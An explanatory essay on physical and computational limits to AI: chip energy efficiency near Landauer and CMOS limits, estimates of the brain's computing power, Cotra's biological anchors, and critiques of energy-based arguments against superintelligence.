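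Only the number of erasures per joule comes from physics. The 10 erasures per FLOP are an assumption about circuits, and a generous one, because an ordinary circuit loses information at every gate. A simple multiplier for 4-bit numbers has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders (which add three bits) and 4 half adders (which add two). With random inputs, each AND gate or full adder loses about 1.2 bits and each half adder loses half a bit, for a total of about 30 bits. The number of gates grows roughly as the square of the precision, so an 8-bit multiplier would lose around 120 bits. That would lower the ceiling by a factor of 12 and narrow the gap to about 5.4 orders of magnitude. To get down to 10 erasures, the chip would have to uncompute its intermediate results, so it would already be partly reversible. A fully reversible chip could exceed the ceiling, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge.

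### The limit of present chip technology

The multiplier circuit comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, who estimated a much lower ceiling. CMOS is the technology of nearly all of today's processors. Ho and colleagues, all three of whom worked at Epoch AI, assumed that chips will go on computing irreversibly with electric charge and keep memory separate from logic. The energy per FLOP is then mostly the sum of two terms:

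E = Q × N + C × L × N × V^2.

Q × N is the energy used to switch transistors. Q is the energy per switch, estimated at between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules. Q has to be well above kT ln 2, because thermal noise would otherwise keep flipping the bits. N is the number of switches per 4-bit FLOP, between 30 and 3,000. The rest of the formula is the energy used to charge the wires, where C is the capacitance per metre, L the average length of a wire (12.5 to 190 nanometres) and V the voltage (0.1 to 0.6 volts). In the middle of these ranges, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP.

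Ho and colleagues drew many random values from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers. The energy grows roughly as the square of the precision, so the estimate for 16-bit numbers is 2.9 × 10^14. The H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip in 2023, reached 1.4 × 10^12, which left room for about a 200-fold improvement. One standard deviation of uncertainty is 0.7 orders of magnitude, which gives a range of roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

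Their limit for 8-bit numbers is about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, roughly 1/25,000 of Forethought's. The difference comes from wires, control circuits and the energy needed for reliable switching, which Landauer's formula leaves out. Forethought accepts the lower figure as the limit for the current paradigm, and counts reaching it as 2 of a possible 6 orders of magnitude of improvement in energy efficiency.

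### Checking the figure against 2026 hardware

As a check, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips has a peak speed of 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, according to the company's specifications. That is 7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, compared with 1.4 × 10^13 for 4-bit numbers and 1.6 × 10^12 for 16-bit numbers. These efficiencies may be somewhat optimistic, because the site's power comes to 2,500 watts per chip and Tom's Hardware reports that a single Rubin can draw 2,300 watts. If every chip ran at full power, that would leave very little for cooling, networking and other processors.

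Forethought's figure of 10^13 is therefore still about right in late 2026, though it was a little high for 8-bit arithmetic when the note came out. Forethought's Landauer ceiling is about 6.6 orders of magnitude away. In 16-bit arithmetic, chips are still a factor of about 180 from the CMOS limit.

At 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is hardly more efficient than the H100 and less efficient than a Meta chip that Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists at 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Much of the recent gain has come from using shorter numbers, which can't continue for long below 4 bits. Manufacturing is still improving, though. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's new process is up to 70 percent more energy-efficient than its 2-nanometre predecessor. If efficiency kept growing by 40 percent a year, chips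 would reach the CMOS limit in about 16 years and Forethought's Landauer ceiling in about 45.

### Energy supply

To turn a limit on FLOP per joule into a limit on total computing, we also need to know how much energy is available. Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and that this share could grow a hundredfold. It estimates that solar power on Earth could add a further factor of 3,000, for a combined increase of 300,000 times, or a little over 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the light the Sun emits would add about 9 more orders of magnitude.

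These figures rest on physical quantities, but they describe what is available, not how hard it would be to build the equipment. The world generates electricity at an average rate of about 3.5 × 10^12 watts. Three thousand times that is about 10^16 watts, more than a third of all the sunlight that falls on land. To generate that much, solar panels would have to cover most of the continents or much of the ocean.

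### Where the software figure comes from

In both versions of Forethought's note, software accounts for more than half the orders of magnitude in the Earth-based total. The original version estimated that better software could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, for a total of 24 with energy from Earth and 33 with the whole output of the Sun. The revised version reduces the software figure to about 12, which lowers the totals to 23 and 32.

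The estimate starts by comparing AI training with human lifetime learning, which takes about 10^24 FLOP, based on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power. Forethought assumes that a future model, which it calls GPT-6, will take 10^29 FLOP to train and that each of its operations will be as useful as one in a brain. Training would then be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. This part of the estimate depends on how much compute the developer uses, and would fall to 4 orders of magnitude with 10^28 FLOP.

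The rest is an estimate of how far human learning falls short of the best possible learning. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, list seven possible improvements:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a brain-sized network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
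| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between minds | 3 to 10 times |

Together, the gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought the top end seemed extremely high and might count some gains twice, so they lowered it to 10. Adding the 5 orders from the comparison with GPT-6 gives 9 to 15, and Forethought takes the midpoint of 12. Without the reduction, the midpoint would have been 14, so this judgement lowered the estimate by a factor of 100. That is about as much as all the improvement Ho and colleagues expect from present chip technology.

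Some of the entries have evidence behind them. The largest is based on a rule for language models, which do best with about 20 words or word fragments of training text for each adjustable number in the network. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if it takes in one per second. By that rule it gets far too little data, but no one knows whether the rule applies to brains. Davidson and Houlden say it is hard to know how much better algorithms and escaping the brain's constraints would add. They admit to "a fair amount of guesswork" overall, and note that the total would be much bigger than any efficiency gain seen so far.

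Forethought adds the seven factors to the chip and energy terms under the heading of physical limits, but none of the seven comes from a law of physics. They also don't give a compute requirement for human-level AI. Davidson and Houlden use the orders of magnitude to describe how much capability could increase with the same training compute, and they think the possible reduction in compute at the same capability could be much smaller. For example, cutting GPT-6's assumed 10^29 FLOP by 12 orders of magnitude would leave 10^17, which a single H100 can perform in under two minutes.

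## Estimating the brain's computing power and the cost of training its equal

Forethought's figure of 10^24 FLOP for human learning is the brain's computing power multiplied by the time a person spends growing up. The computing power is much harder to measure than the time, because a brain doesn't perform floating-point operations and neuroscientists don't know in detail how it computes.

The most thorough estimate is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when AI might match people. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a brain can. He assumed the computer has the right software and enough memory, and warned that the software may be very hard to create.

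Studying the brain can show how much computing would be enough, but not the minimum required, because evolution may not have found the most efficient design. In a shorter account for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when there is only one existing bridge to study. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If it is made of steel, the planner must also work out how many bricks do the job of a given amount of steel. Estimates based on the brain depend on a similar conversion, which could be wrong.

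### Counting spikes

Carlsmith puts most weight on his "mechanistic method", which estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's cells closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. A process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest. Simulating every molecule would take far too much computing power.

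Most of the signalling that neuroscientists study consists of spikes, electrical pulses that neurons send to one another across connections called synapses. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith finds it most plausible that an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, which would mean that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second.

Each arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. Simple models represent this with about one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

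The model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this. The top of that range is enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the electric currents through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith thinks most computational neuroscientists would consider that much detail unnecessary. For 10^11 neurons, this again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, so adding it leaves the overall range about the same.

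Learning is one of the largest uncertainties in this estimate. Synapses change strength with experience, and a model has to compute the changes. Many of them happen slowly, which suggests they need little computation, and several standard models of learning need no more than 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike, an amount the range already covers. Carlsmith also considered the brain's other signals, such as molecules called neuropeptides, which neurons release. By one estimate it takes several hundred spikes to release one packet of them, and they drift slowly to whole groups of cells. He concluded that such signals matter to behaviour but probably add little to the computation required.

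Different modelling choices give much higher figures. If a model had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrived, even one FLOP per update would require 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. One research group trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron, and using a network of that size for every neuron could take 10^21 FLOP/s. The figure could also be lower, because neurons are noisy and many of them do similar things, so a program might not need to model them one by one. Carlsmith found the arguments for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one.

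### Scaling up from vision

Another approach is to scale up from a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye that processes images. He estimated that a computer could match the retina's detection of edges and motion with 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses, which puts the whole brain at 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second.

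Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the firing of its output cells need around 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, which scales up to 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for a brain. Carlsmith gives these estimates little weight. One of the networks uses about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell if it predicts 2,500 cells at once, but 2 × 10^9 if it predicts the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, and he sees no clear way to choose between the two figures.

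The visual cortex, which receives signals from the retina, allows a similar comparison with programs that classify images. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier with roughly human accuracy on a standard test, takes 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognize about ten images per second, so matching their pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. To get from there to the brain, Carlsmith had to guess how much of the visual cortex is busy with this kind of task and how much more computing a program would need to be as reliable as a person:

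| Share of the visual cortex at work on the task | Increase needed to match people fully | Estimate for the whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| 1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| 0.3% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

He calls these inputs "very made-up". More data may not settle them, because the visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, and might not have a definite fraction devoted to classifying images. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

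He also mentions a method he didn't vet, based on how fast the brain moves information. AI Impacts, a research group, treated each spike crossing a synapse as one step in a standard test of communication speed. Supercomputers have 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second they complete on this test, and the same ratio would give the brain 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead compared the brain's communication speed with that of a single graphics chip from 2017, which suggested 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

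### What 20 watts allows

Carlsmith's remaining method starts from physics. The brain uses about 20 watts and has to release its heat into blood and bone at about 310 kelvin. Under Landauer's principle, erasing a random bit at that temperature releases at least 3.0 × 10^-21 joules of heat, so the brain can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Perhaps 40 percent of the brain's energy goes to upkeep, such as making proteins, but excluding that share would lower the limit by less than half.

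If the brain calculated the way a digital chip does, the limit on erasures would also limit its FLOP/s. If each 8-bit operation erased only the minimum of 8 bits, 20 watts would allow at most 9 × 10^20 operations per second. According to one analysis Carlsmith cites, an efficient 8-bit multiplier erases 512 bits per operation, including intermediate results, which would lower the maximum to about 10^19.

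But nobody knows whether the brain's operations resemble a chip's. Carlsmith uses his bridge again to explain the problem. Suppose each brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used no more than 100,000 pounds. If they built it with bricks, 100,000 bricks are enough for another. But if they used steel, they may have needed hardly any mortar, so we can't use the mortar to work out how many bricks a new bridge would take. Similarly, the brain could do work that would take a computer many FLOP while erasing few bits.

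Factoring is an example of a computation that has no minimum heat but can still take an enormous number of operations. A product of two primes has only one pair of prime factors, so replacing it with those factors loses no information and therefore has no minimum heat.

Carlsmith therefore needs two further claims to turn the limit on erasures into a limit on FLOP/s, and neither follows from Landauer's principle. The first is that the simplest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average. The second is that one FLOP is enough to reproduce such an operation.

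### What the physicists said

The physicist Jess Riedel accepted both steps. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), he was "very convinced" that the brain can't erase more than about 10^22 bits per second, and he thought it very unlikely that reproducing the brain's work would take more than one FLOP per erased bit. One of his reasons was that perception discards information. When a rock flies towards someone's head, trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain must reduce them to a choice between dodging left and right. His conclusion assumes that a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation with modest overhead, and he said he would be fairly shocked if this were false.

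Jared Kaplan, another physicist, told Carlsmith that he expected computing systems in general to erase about one bit per operation, because there are few complicated things you can do with a single bit before erasing it. Christiano disagreed that erasing is the natural default. He said that if evolution had access to useful mechanisms that don't erase information, brains may have relied on them from the start. Michael Frank, the specialist in reversible computing, also thought some of the brain's computation might be nearly thermodynamically reversible.

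In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute accepted the calculation as a first rough bound on erasures, but said that a rigorous version would take a large research project. Landauer's original formula applies to a simple system with two equally likely states and surroundings at one temperature, whereas the brain constantly takes in new information, performs many computations at once and contains several heat baths. Wolpert still expected the method to greatly overestimate the brain's computing.

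Wolpert and Riedel disagreed about whether reversible computing could get around the limit. Wolpert argued that it saves nothing in a reusable machine, because its users must eventually erase both the input and everything the machine stored along the way. Riedel replied that in most interesting computations the intermediate data are far larger than the input and output, and that a reversible machine can clear the intermediate data without erasing them, as Bennett's procedure does by running the computation backward.

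A brain would need very little power to erase its inputs alone. By one estimate in Carlsmith's report, each retina sends about 20 million bits per second to the brain. Erasing this input from both eyes would require about 10^-13 watts. If the brain could do the rest of its computing reversibly, its 20 watts would hardly limit how much it could compute.

The case against such a brain comes from what biologists know about its parts. A single spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 kT of energy. Signals travel partly by diffusion, which is irreversible, and cells have to amplify them above the noise. Even one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, releases about 25 kT, and Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, so this would limit it to the equivalent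 of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith finds this evidence from the brain's hardware stronger than the arguments about erasing bits. He also points out that it barely uses Landauer's principle. It compares the energy neurons consume with a guess about how much useful work they get from it, so kT ln 2 is no longer an especially important amount of energy.

### Carlsmith's conclusions

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and less than 10 percent likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He stresses that these are personal judgements, and suspects that his choice of experts favoured lower figures.

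Ten V100 graphics chips would match the lower figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. Each cost about 10,000 dollars in 2020 and had a peak speed of 10^14 FLOP/s. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, people have for years had hardware fast enough to run a human-level mind, but not the software.

People often quote 10^15 FLOP/s as the speed of the brain, which is a different claim from Carlsmith's. He argues that a number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain isn't well defined, just as no number of bricks is equivalent to a steel bridge. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* quotes an analysis that similarly distinguishes his estimate of the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms from a measurement of the computation the brain performs. Lloyd and Reilly's counts of molecules and spikes, which range from about 10^12 to 10^19 per second, are attempts to measure the brain's own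 computation, so they can't confirm or refute his estimate.

### Is the brain close to its physical limits?

The engineer Jacob Cannell argues that a spike isn't wasteful, even though it uses ten billion times kT. In a summary that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel included in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Cannell claims that the brain is close to the best practical design for a computer of about 10 watts. If so, engineers would have little room to improve on its energy use with ordinary irreversible hardware.

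Cannell's argument assumes that a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by a stored weight, with many ions carrying the result at once. Random variation in the number of ions limits the precision. β bits of precision require roughly 2^(2β) ions, because the noise grows with the square root of their number. Eight bits require about 65,000 ions, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. At a tenth of an electronvolt per ion, each multiplication takes about 10^-15 joules, so 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second take 0.1 to 1 watt.

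He then adds the energy used by the wiring. By his estimate the brain has about a million kilometres of nerve fibre, and sending a bit reliably along an ordinary wire takes roughly one electronvolt per nanometre. At ten bits per second, the wiring uses about another watt. The total is around a tenth of what the brain consumes, so on these assumptions evolution left room to make the brain about ten times more energy-efficient.

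DaemonicSigil (2023) replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that none of these energy requirements comes from thermodynamics. A machine can recover most of the energy it uses to represent a bit and needs to release only kT ln 2 when it erases one. It can also multiply digitally, which requires a minimum of less than a third of an electronvolt for 8-bit numbers. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which don't recover the energy, and agreed that he should say so more consistently.

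With that qualification, the claim is about engineering, and the result depends heavily on the assumed precision. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus. A 5-bit synapse needs only about 1,000 ions, which cuts the minimum energy 64-fold. But he argues that the average minimum energy falls much less, because the most precise synapses account for most of it.

One commenter in the prize discussion asked how a process could be near any limit when each spike releases about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules at a synapse and the cells must then pump them back. Cannell again answered that the brain needs such large numbers for precision. Another commenter, Max H, doubted that all this precision is useful. Programmers can remove many connections from a large artificial network without changing its behaviour much, and he expected the same of the brain.

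Max H's objection matters more for how much computation intelligence requires. Even if every synapse multiplies using as little energy as physics and engineering allow, a different program might reach the same answers with far fewer multiplications. Cannell argues that the brain's learning methods are efficient too, mainly on the grounds that artificial networks trained on similar tasks develop similar features, but he describes this part of his case as softer and less quantitative.

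### A human-level mind on a gaming computer

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the required compute is well below Carlsmith's central estimate. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75 percent probability that one gaming computer of January 2023, with an RTX 4090 graphics card, could run at human speed an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumed that researchers already know how to build such an AI and have spent a few years making it efficient.

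He starts with Carlsmith's count of spikes but takes the low end of several ranges. He thinks 10^14 synapses are much more likely than 10^15, and a firing rate of 0.1 per second is more likely than 1. He also allows one FLOP per arriving spike instead of up to 100. This gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for simulating the neurons.

Byrnes then argues that nobody would need to simulate the neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that multiplies them, which takes orders of magnitude more work. Similarly, the Super Nintendo console ran at about 3 megahertz, but emulating it perfectly required a 3-gigahertz computer. Less faithful emulators played the same games on 25-megahertz machines. For a program that runs the brain's learning methods directly, Byrnes divides his estimate by perhaps 100, a factor he admits he doesn't justify.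 This leaves about 10^12 FLOP/s or less, so he regards 10^14 as a very conservative upper bound. The RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

Memory may be a tighter constraint than speed. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of useful information, which the card could read through 100 times per second. In 2024 he raised the figure to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized 9,000 books. The card's memory can't hold 100 gigabytes, and the card could read through that much only ten times per second. Byrnes didn't change his probabilities, because he thinks a mind uses only a small part of its knowledge at any moment. Cannell argued that the AI would need about 1,000 such cards, because the brain's many synapses use more memory to reduce computing, and a compressed version would lose that reduction.

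Like Carlsmith, Byrnes argues that a certain computing budget is enough. His main reason for choosing a lower budget is a guess about how much less computing a direct program would need than a simulation, and nobody can check that guess without having the program.

### From running a mind to training one

All these figures are for running a mind that already exists. Developers also have to train it, which takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that takes 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took 10^19 to train. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI, by which she meant AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), compares the training with several biological processes that she calls anchors.

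The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. If an AI could learn as efficiently as a person, 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train it. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5 percent. A newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and programmers don't know how to copy it.

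Three neural-network anchors together received 65 percent. They assume a network that takes about as much computing to run as a brain, with some allowance for being less efficient, but learns as artificial networks do. The training cost is then

training FLOP = F × H × N,

where F is the FLOP per second of the AI's experience, N the number of examples it needs, and H the length of one example in seconds. Experiments with smaller networks suggest that N grows with the size of the network. H depends on how long the AI has to act before it can find out whether it did well. Predicting the next word gives feedback at once, while running a company might take months. With F at 10^16 and N at 10^15, for instance, examples of one second give 10^31 FLOP, and examples of 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, give 10^37. Cotra used short, medium and long values of H because no one knew which kind of training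 would be needed.

The evolution anchor is the highest estimate, and covers the possibility that training has to repeat the whole search that produced the human brain. Cotra estimated that all nervous systems over about a billion years performed 10^41 FLOP, which implies an average of a few times 10^24 FLOP/s for all the animals alive at one time. Although evolution did produce people, this figure may not be a safe upper limit, because it covers only the animals' nervous systems, and a programmer repeating the process would also have to simulate the world they lived in.

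The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, and each depends on assumptions about learning that physics can't settle. All but the evolution anchor also depend on the estimate of the brain's speed. If that estimate rises tenfold, the lifetime anchor rises tenfold, and the neural-network anchors rise more because a larger network also needs more training examples.

Cotra estimated when developers could afford the training by projecting how fast chips would get cheaper, how much developers would spend and how fast better methods would reduce the compute needed. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

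### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. The brain runs on 20 watts, he noted, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful. He argued that the same is true of computing operations. An AI would reach its abilities by a different method, so the number of operations that a brain or evolution used has no known relation to the number the AI needs.

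Yudkowsky also pointed to an earlier forecast by Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second and expected human-level AI around 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed by 2002, but no one knew how to program them to match human intelligence. Yudkowsky expected new methods to change the compute requirement so much that a forecast based on 2020 methods would be useless, and he thought AGI would probably come before Cotra's median.

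Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the anchors to set rough bounds rather than to pick a year. If even the more expensive anchors become affordable within the century, that is a reason to expect transformative AI by then, whatever method turns out to work. On this reading, the anchors only have to be at least as large as the amount of computing AI will need, even if they don't describe how it will learn.

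Karnofsky's defence is the same as Carlsmith's point about the bridge, but it is weaker for training a system than for running one. We know that a brain-sized system can think, because brains do. No one has shown that any of the training budgets is enough for a known learning method. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the biological numbers don't determine the requirement, but it gives no number to replace them.

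Byrnes noticed a gap between humans and AI that neither side explains well. Raising an engineer takes about 20 years, so the training takes about 20 times as much computing as one year of the engineer's work. Karnofsky, extrapolating from language models, had suggested that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes considered the explanation that brains are large enough to benefit from millions of years of learning but die too soon, and doubted that this accounts for most of the gap. Training AI at close to the human ratio would take seven orders of magnitude less computing than Karnofsky's ratio implies, a difference much larger than the uncertainty in Carlsmith's main range.

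### The anchors in late 2026

Developers have already trained AI models with more computation than the lifetime anchor. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, about a third of the anchor, and by Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 took 500 times the anchor. This shows that that much computation alone doesn't produce a human mind, but it doesn't refute the anchor, which assumes that an AI learns as efficiently as a person.

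The higher neural-network anchors are still far out of reach. The 100-megawatt data centre of Rubin chips would take about 450 years to perform 10^31 FLOP at its peak 8-bit speed. No 2026 model can have been trained with that much computation, yet the best ones outperform most experts on some kinds of mathematics and programming. For those abilities, at least, the medium, long and evolution anchors were much too high.

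Part of the reason is that methods improved faster than Cotra assumed. She expected the compute needed for a fixed performance to halve every two to three years, a three- to sixfold drop between 2020 and 2025. At the threefold annual rate that Genewein and colleagues use, the compute needed fell about 240-fold over the same period. On that basis, matching Grok 4's training with 2020 methods would have taken about 10^29 FLOP.

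This supports Yudkowsky's view that the computing required depends on the method, and his suspicion that Cotra's dates were too late. However, the gains came from larger neural networks and steady improvements to their training, as Cotra assumed in her anchors, not from an entirely new approach. She also defines transformative AI as bringing economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so progress in mathematics and programming doesn't yet show which anchor, if any, was right.

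Forecasters still use the brain estimate. Forethought's 2025 estimate of how far AI software could improve starts from 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime. If the brain needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, as in Carlsmith's main range, a lifetime of learning takes 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. GPT-6, which Forethought assumes will take 10^29 FLOP to train, would then be 3 to 7 orders of magnitude less efficient than a person, instead of 5. Forethought's total of 23 orders of magnitude for possible progress on Earth would become 21 to 25, without counting uncertainty in its other terms.

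## Arguments that energy or chip limits rule out superintelligence

Some researchers have used estimates of the brain's computing to argue that superintelligence is out of reach. They usually estimate how much computing a brain's work would take, calculate how much energy chips would use to do it, and compare the result with the supply of electricity. A newer argument is that chips are about to stop improving.

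### An energy equation for superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate the power a superintelligence would consume by multiplying four numbers:

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s.

E_brain is the power of a human brain, which the paper takes to be 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more energy computers use than a brain for the same work, and the paper's estimate is 2.7 × 10^14. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to surpass, and s is the margin.

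For G, they assume that 1 percent of the world's 8 billion people mainly plan and coordinate human activity, and that these people spend 10 percent of their lives doing it. This equals 8 million brains working full time. For s, they use 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The product is 7.8 × 10^22 watts. In 2022 the United States could generate about 1.2 × 10^12 watts, and all the sunlight that reaches the Earth delivers less than 2 × 10^17 watts.

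Nearly all of this number comes from f. Stiefel and Coggan calculated it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took more than eight hours on a supercomputer drawing 270 kilowatts. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so they scaled the power up to 2.7 gigawatts and concluded that a brain is 9 × 10^8 times more efficient. They then multiplied by 3 × 10^5 because the simulation ran slower than a real brain.

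Both factors are too large. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2 × 10^8, and eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so the slowdown is about 3 × 10^4. With these corrections, f is 6.5 × 10^12, roughly a fortieth of the published value.

The corrected total, 1.9 × 10^21 watts, is still absurdly high. But Stiefel and Coggan also give an optimistic estimate for a machine that has to surpass only one person and uses a simplified model a thousand times more efficient than the simulation. They get 10^13 watts, about eight times what the United States can generate. The corrected figure is 2.3 × 10^11 watts, about a fifth of US capacity. This contradicts their claim that under any reasonable assumptions the machine would need orders of magnitude more power than a large industrial country.

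### How much depends on the simulation

The Blue Brain simulation used about 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for those eight hours. Simulating a whole human brain at the same level of detail and in real time would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s. That is 400 million times Carlsmith's central estimate of what is enough to match a brain. It is also 400 times 10^21 FLOP/s, a level he thought had a less than 10 percent chance of being too low.

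The equation gives very different answers with other values for the computing and the chips:

| Computing for each brain | Hardware | Power for each brain | Power for a superintelligence (G × s = 24 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed simulation, as published | Blue Brain supercomputer | 3.2 × 10^15 W | 7.8 × 10^22 W |
| Detailed simulation, corrected | Blue Brain supercomputer | 7.8 × 10^13 W | 1.9 × 10^21 W |
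| Detailed simulation, corrected | Rubin data centre | 2.6 × 10^11 W | 6.3 × 10^18 W |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | Rubin data centre | 625 W | 1.5 × 10^10 W |

The Rubin rows understate the power needed, because they use the chips' peak efficiency for 16-bit numbers. Real programs run below that peak, and a biological simulation may need numbers with more bits. Even so, better chips reduce the power only by a factor of 300, whereas replacing the detailed simulation with Carlsmith's estimate reduces it by a factor of 400 million. The power in the last row is 15 gigawatts, a little over 1 percent of US generating capacity.

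Stiefel and Coggan reject such a low figure because they assume that equal intelligence takes an equal amount of computation. They rule out "shortcuts" through clever programming, and they don't count an AI's success at navigating a maze or at writing as evidence that shortcuts exist. They also call their estimate a lower bound, since the simulation leaves out much of what happens inside cells. Adding those processes would increase the computation needed to simulate a brain, but it would not show that thinking requires them.

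Physics does not forbid a machine with the abilities Stiefel and Coggan describe. Eight million human brains use about 100 megawatts, as much as one data centre, and three times that many would use about 300 megawatts. Stiefel and Coggan accept that superintelligence is possible in principle, but they expect it to require organic molecules that compute as cells do. Their argument is against building it with semiconductor chips.

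### Sandberg's reply to an earlier estimate

The physicist Lawrence Krauss had made a similar argument years before. He calculated that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, a trillion times the 10 watts he assumed a brain uses. If chips doubled in efficiency every three years, they would take about 120 years to match the brain's efficiency.

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, replied to Krauss in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. He noted that energy per operation had been halving every 1.57 years, which would cut the wait to about 63 years. The world's computers used an average of about 25 nanojoules per operation, so he also calculated that Krauss's 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates for the brain. At Rubin's peak efficiency for 16-bit numbers, the same number of operations per second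 would now take about 250 megawatts, a 40,000th of Krauss's figure. The drop is partly because Sandberg's 25 nanojoules was an average that included many old machines.

His main objection was that anyone who assumes a number of operations for the brain and converts it into energy can get "any answer you want". One study of simulated neurons found that they lose about one bit of information per spike. If real neurons do the same and fire about once per second, the brain loses 10^11 bits per second, and the minimum power needed to erase that many bits, by Landauer's limit, is less than a billionth of a watt.

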